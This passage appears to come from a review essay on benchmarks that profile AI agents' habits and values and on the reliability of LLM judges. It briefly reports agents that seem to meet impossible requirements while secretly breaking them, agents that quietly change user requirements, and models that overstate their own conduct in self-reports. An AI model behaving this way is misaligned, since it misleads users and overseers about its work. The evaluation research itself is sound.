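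Some of the labels are not neutral, though. One describes an agent that appears to meet impossible requirements but secretly breaks them, and another describes an agent that never applies a requirement it knows about. An airline would count both as mistakes. It could keep the labels and have its staff rate how good each behaviour is for its customers, which would make AgentHabit much closer to an anchored scale.

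As with McBer's competency models, a habit that all eight models share would probably not have become a scale, however much it annoyed users.

### Human values on the same tasks

To test the scales, Song and colleagues collected another 408 trajectories from the same eight models on 17 new tasks. Three LLM judges rated every trajectory using three frameworks. The first was the new scales. The second was a set of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, such as security and benevolence, each rated on a six-point scale. The third was Act-ONOMY, a list of 46 agent actions that Gao and colleagues published in 2026 to help people interpret trajectories and oversee agents.

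A simple statistical program then had to identify which of two known models produced each of two trajectories on the same task, based on the trajectories' ratings. It was trained on the other 16 tasks, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| | AgentHabit | Act-ONOMY | Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models told apart | 92.2% | 87.2% | 72.8% |
| Same label for two runs of one model | 63.9% | 81.2% | 61.6% |
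| Same label for two different models | 52.5% | 76.9% | 56.9% |
| Agreement between judges (AC1) | .718 | .755 | .383 |

The new scales were clearly the best at telling models apart. But the researchers built them from differences between these same eight models, so the test shows that the scales work on new tasks, not how well they distinguish other models. A measure can also identify a model without capturing anything important about it, as heavy use of em dashes can. Act-ONOMY, which only records which actions occurred, came within about five percentage points of the new scales.

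The agreement figures need some care. AC1 is a statistic that adjusts for chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over the K labels, divided by K − 1, where p is each label's share of the ratings. AC1 treats the labels as unordered, so a 4 and a 5 for benevolence count as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 6. Suppose two judges use all six ratings equally often, give the same rating half the time and are never more than one point apart. Chance agreement is .17, and AC1 is (.50 − .17)/(1 − .17), or about .40. The .383 for human values may therefore come from judges whose ratings were usually close, even if often not identical.

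Act-ONOMY's .755 may be too high for the opposite reason. If two judges each tag an action as present in a random 5% of trajectories, they agree 90.5% of the time because both nearly always mark it absent. AC1's formula puts chance agreement at only .095, so AC1 is about .90 even though the tags are random. AgentHabit's labels are more evenly spread, so its .718 is more informative than Act-ONOMY's slightly higher figure.

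### Giving each task its own value rubric

The poor results for human values could mean that the values don't suit agents, or that this was a bad way to measure them. A request to split an advertising budget gives an agent few chances to show benevolence, and a judge with only a general definition has to decide what counts as benevolence in that task.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid both problems. Each of its 4,335 tasks contains an unstated conflict between two values and comes with two model trajectories, one favouring each value. A language model drafted a separate rubric for every task. Each rubric item has three anchors, which describe the behaviour that earns 0, 1 or 2 points. Psychologists checked all the tasks and rubrics and rewrote those they found unsound. An LLM judge then matches what the agent did to one of these descriptions, which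 is a much narrower job than rating the agent's benevolence from 1 to 6.

This is Smith and Kendall's kind of anchoring, applied to one task at a time. It should make judges agree more, but comparing its results with those of Song and colleagues can't show how much the anchors help, because the tasks also differ. To find out, researchers could have the same judges rate the same trajectories twice, once with a general definition and once with the task's own rubric.

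A tailored rubric also makes it harder to know whether scores from different tasks measure the same thing. "Loyalty" might mean keeping a supplier in one task and protecting a colleague's secret in another. Even if judges agreed perfectly on both, the agents rated loyal in the first task might not be rated loyal in the second. That would be an exercise effect, which careful anchors wouldn't remove.

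Another possible reason why values failed to distinguish models is that the models have similar values. Dong and colleagues tested 14 models and found that they ranked the values in much the same order. For example, among the personality dimensions in a set called HEXACO, conscientiousness was in the top three for 12 models, and honesty-humility was in the bottom two for 13. If models are this similar, even a perfect measure of their values would distinguish them poorly.

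I wouldn't conclude from the ranking that agents are conscientious. An agent that just does its assigned job may look conscientious in almost any task, and a value's rank depends partly on how demanding its anchors are.

### Stable across tasks, under one set of conditions

In the main AgentHabit benchmark, 18 models each did 86 new tasks three times. A model's profile is the share of its trajectories that received each label on each scale. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions and offered an alternative when a user's requirements conflicted. Qwen and Google models more often left assumptions unstated or changed the requirements without clearly saying so. If a model doesn't state that its travel plan assumes a car, a user who relies on public transport might find out only after booking a hotel.

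Song and colleagues measure how far apart two profiles are on a scale with

distance = ½ × sum of |share in profile A − share in profile B|

and average this over the scales. If one agent asks and waits in 60% of cases and states an assumption in the other 40%, and another agent does the reverse, the distance is ½ × (.20 + .20), or .20. Similarity is 1 minus the distance, so here it is .80, which is also the average for pairs of models in the study. The three GPT-5.6 models had an average similarity of .93. The three Claude models had only .77, so buying a different model from the same developer doesn't guarantee the same habits.

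To test whether the profiles were stable, the researchers built profiles from a random 10% of the tasks and matched each one to the nearest profile built from the other 90%. The nearest profile belonged to the same model 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% by chance, and to a model from the same family 99% of the time. When each side had half the tasks, the same-model figure rose to 90%.

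These results support reading the profiles as traits, because the tasks on the two sides of the comparison were different. They also fit Epstein's argument about averages. A profile from a single task matched the right model only 42% of the time, and in the earlier test, two runs of the same model on the same task received the same label only 11 percentage points more often than runs of two different models. A profile can therefore describe what a model tends to do but poorly predict what it will do on its next task.

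The matching uses all the scales together, so it doesn't show that each one measures a stable habit. A model could be recognisable from its searching and its use of emoji even if its handling of missing information varied from task to task. An employer who cares about how a model handles missing information would need to know whether its scores on that scale are stable.

The larger problem is that only the tasks varied, while every agent had the same system prompt, tools and kind of simulated user. These shared conditions can't alone make one model differ from another, but the differences might depend on them. For instance, one model may ask more questions than another only when the harness provides a tool for asking, and the ranking could reverse in an airline's own chat system without that tool. Assessment centres would have a similar problem if every exercise were a role-play with the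 same actor.

People rated the simulated user's messages as natural (4.55 out of 5), but this doesn't show that real users would push the agents in the same directions. The models' settings also varied. DeepSeek's model, for example, ran with its reasoning switched off, while most of the others reasoned before answering, so its profile describes how it works with reasoning off.

Dong and colleagues ran agents in four harnesses and found that the harness changed the values the agents showed, and that the effect depended on the model. Habits may vary less between harnesses than values do, but a fair test of AgentHabit would profile models in one harness and try to recognise them in another.

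Banerjee and Raichura (2026) also measured whether agents behave consistently across tasks. According to Song and colleagues, Banerjee and Raichura chose the features in advance and weighted them by how much each contributes to success. This weighting makes the measure more relevant to an employer who wants reliable results but less suited to describing style, because a habit that has no effect on success would receive little weight even if every user noticed it.

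### Self-reports, prompts and fine-tuning

Running 86 tasks is expensive, so Song and colleagues tested whether they could ask the models about their behaviour instead. Fourteen models answered one multiple-choice question per scale about what they usually do. Their answers matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the scales, compared with 33.3% for random answers.

Even that overstates how well the models described themselves, because their self-reports also matched other models' behaviour 48.7% of the time. The self-reports mostly described how such models behave in general. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as its self-report matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the scales and other models' behaviour on 31.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 described other models better than itself.

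The models sometimes described their behaviour too favourably. When users criticised their work, the models said in 96% of answers that they would explicitly admit the mistake, but they did so in only 23% of the relevant trajectories. They also made errors in the other direction, reporting that they followed users' requirements inconsistently far more often than they did (68% compared with 27%). As with the personality questionnaires, behaviour still has to be observed even when the answers about it are consistent.

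The researchers next told two of Google's Gemma models to adopt their rarest behaviour on each scale. On average across the scales, the share of trajectories with the requested behaviour rose from about 3% to 22% in the smaller model and from 4% to 23% in the larger one. An instruction to use decorative symbols throughout worked almost every time, but an instruction to cite sources for every important claim raised the larger model's rate of doing so only from 4.1% to 6.6%.

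Scales that are hard to shift with instructions don't necessarily measure deeper traits than the others. A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't carry it out, or because the occasion never arises. For example, one instruction told the agent to drop a requirement and restore it after a reminder, which it can do only if the user gives one. Asking for the rarest behaviour also sets an extreme target, and an airline that wants its agent to ask one more question might be much more likely to succeed.

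The scales that moved most in one Gemma model also moved most in the other (a correlation of .91). Two or three very large changes could account for much of that correlation, and the rank-order correlation was lower, at .69. The similarity is still useful to a developer who wants to try an instruction on a small model first.

Fine-tuning had even less effect. The researchers trained the smaller Gemma model on Claude Opus 5's trajectories, either to imitate them or to prefer them to its own. Its similarity to Opus was .604 before training, and .601 and .607 afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant.

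This is weaker evidence that habits are built into a model than it first appears, because the training was very light. The imitation version used 258 trajectories and made 27 updates to a small set of added weights, which may have been too little to change much of anything. The result shows that a developer can't copy another model's habits with this little training, but it doesn't show what longer training would do.

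### Language models as raters

All these profiles depend on an LLM judge. Song and colleagues chose Qwen3.8-27B after comparing four candidates' labels with those of three people, who labelled 17 trajectories on every scale. On average, each pair of people agreed on 63% of the labels. All three agreed on 47%, and each chose a different label on 7%. Where at least two people agreed, Qwen's label matched theirs 84% of the time.

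This is a good result for the judge, but it excludes the 7% of cases that people found hardest, and the researchers chose the winning judge using the same 17 trajectories. The disagreement between people also shows that some of the scales are unclear and need better rules.

The judge rates one scale at a time without knowing which model produced the trajectory. This should limit the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every rating. Knowing a trajectory's label on one scale reduced the uncertainty about its label on another by only 3.4% on average, so the 23 labels evidently didn't all come from one general impression. Some pairs of scales do overlap heavily, such as how often an agent searches and when it searches. The analysis also concerns single trajectories, so it doesn't show that the models' average tendencies form 23 separate traits.

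Consistency is weaker evidence that the judges' labels are correct, because a judge can be consistently wrong and several judges can make the same mistake. When the three judges in the earlier test labelled the same trajectory again, their agreement with themselves was .851.

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such mistakes by revising the judge's instructions. Their benchmark has 129 tasks from real users of coding agents. It scores the software an agent delivers, not how the agent worked, from 0 to 2 on each of 11 dimensions, such as readability and robustness. Two people separately scored a set of deliverables, and the researchers revised the anchors until the two agreed better. A third person then read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the software and set the reference scores. The researchers compared the judge's scores with these and repeatedly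 rewrote the judge's anchors to specify what evidence to look for and how serious a defect had to be.

This resembles frame-of-reference training, except that the researchers change the form instead of the rater. The results were mixed. The judge and the reference agreed 93.0% of the time on whether a deliverable was at least partly adequate on a dimension, almost the same as the human figure of 92.9%. Shi and colleagues take this as support for replacing some human assessment. But if nearly all deliverables are at least partly adequate, much of the agreement could be due to chance, as with the Remote Labor Index.

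Agreement was much lower when measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. Across the dimensions, kappa averaged .173 between the judge and the reference, compared with .542 between the human raters and the reference. That comparison favours the human raters, because the person who set the reference had seen their scores. Comparing the raters directly is fairer, and the judge still did worse. Kappa was .341 between the two people and .144 between the judge and them. On readability, kappa between the two people was .000, probably because it can be very low when almost every score is the same.

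Some of the judge's largest shortfalls were on dimensions that require using the software. On whether the code runs, its kappa with the reference was .287, compared with .762 for people, and its scores were too high on average. On architecture, the judge and people agreed with the reference about equally well (.387 and .397). An evaluator could reasonably let such a judge assess a program's design and have a person or an ordinary automatic test check that the program works.

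Some evidence also suggests that the judge's criticisms are useful. When agents revised their work using feedback based on its scores, their total scores rose by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 when they were given the original request again. However, the same judge scored the revisions, so some of the extra gain may come from agents adapting to that judge's scoring. A browser check provided stronger evidence in one case, confirming that an agent had replaced a placeholder page with working forms and navigation.

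The published scores for separate dimensions are unconvincing. In every combination of model, harness and round, the score for whether the code runs is exactly 2.0 points below the score for meeting the user's requirements. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern, so the breakdown can't show that different models are better at different dimensions.
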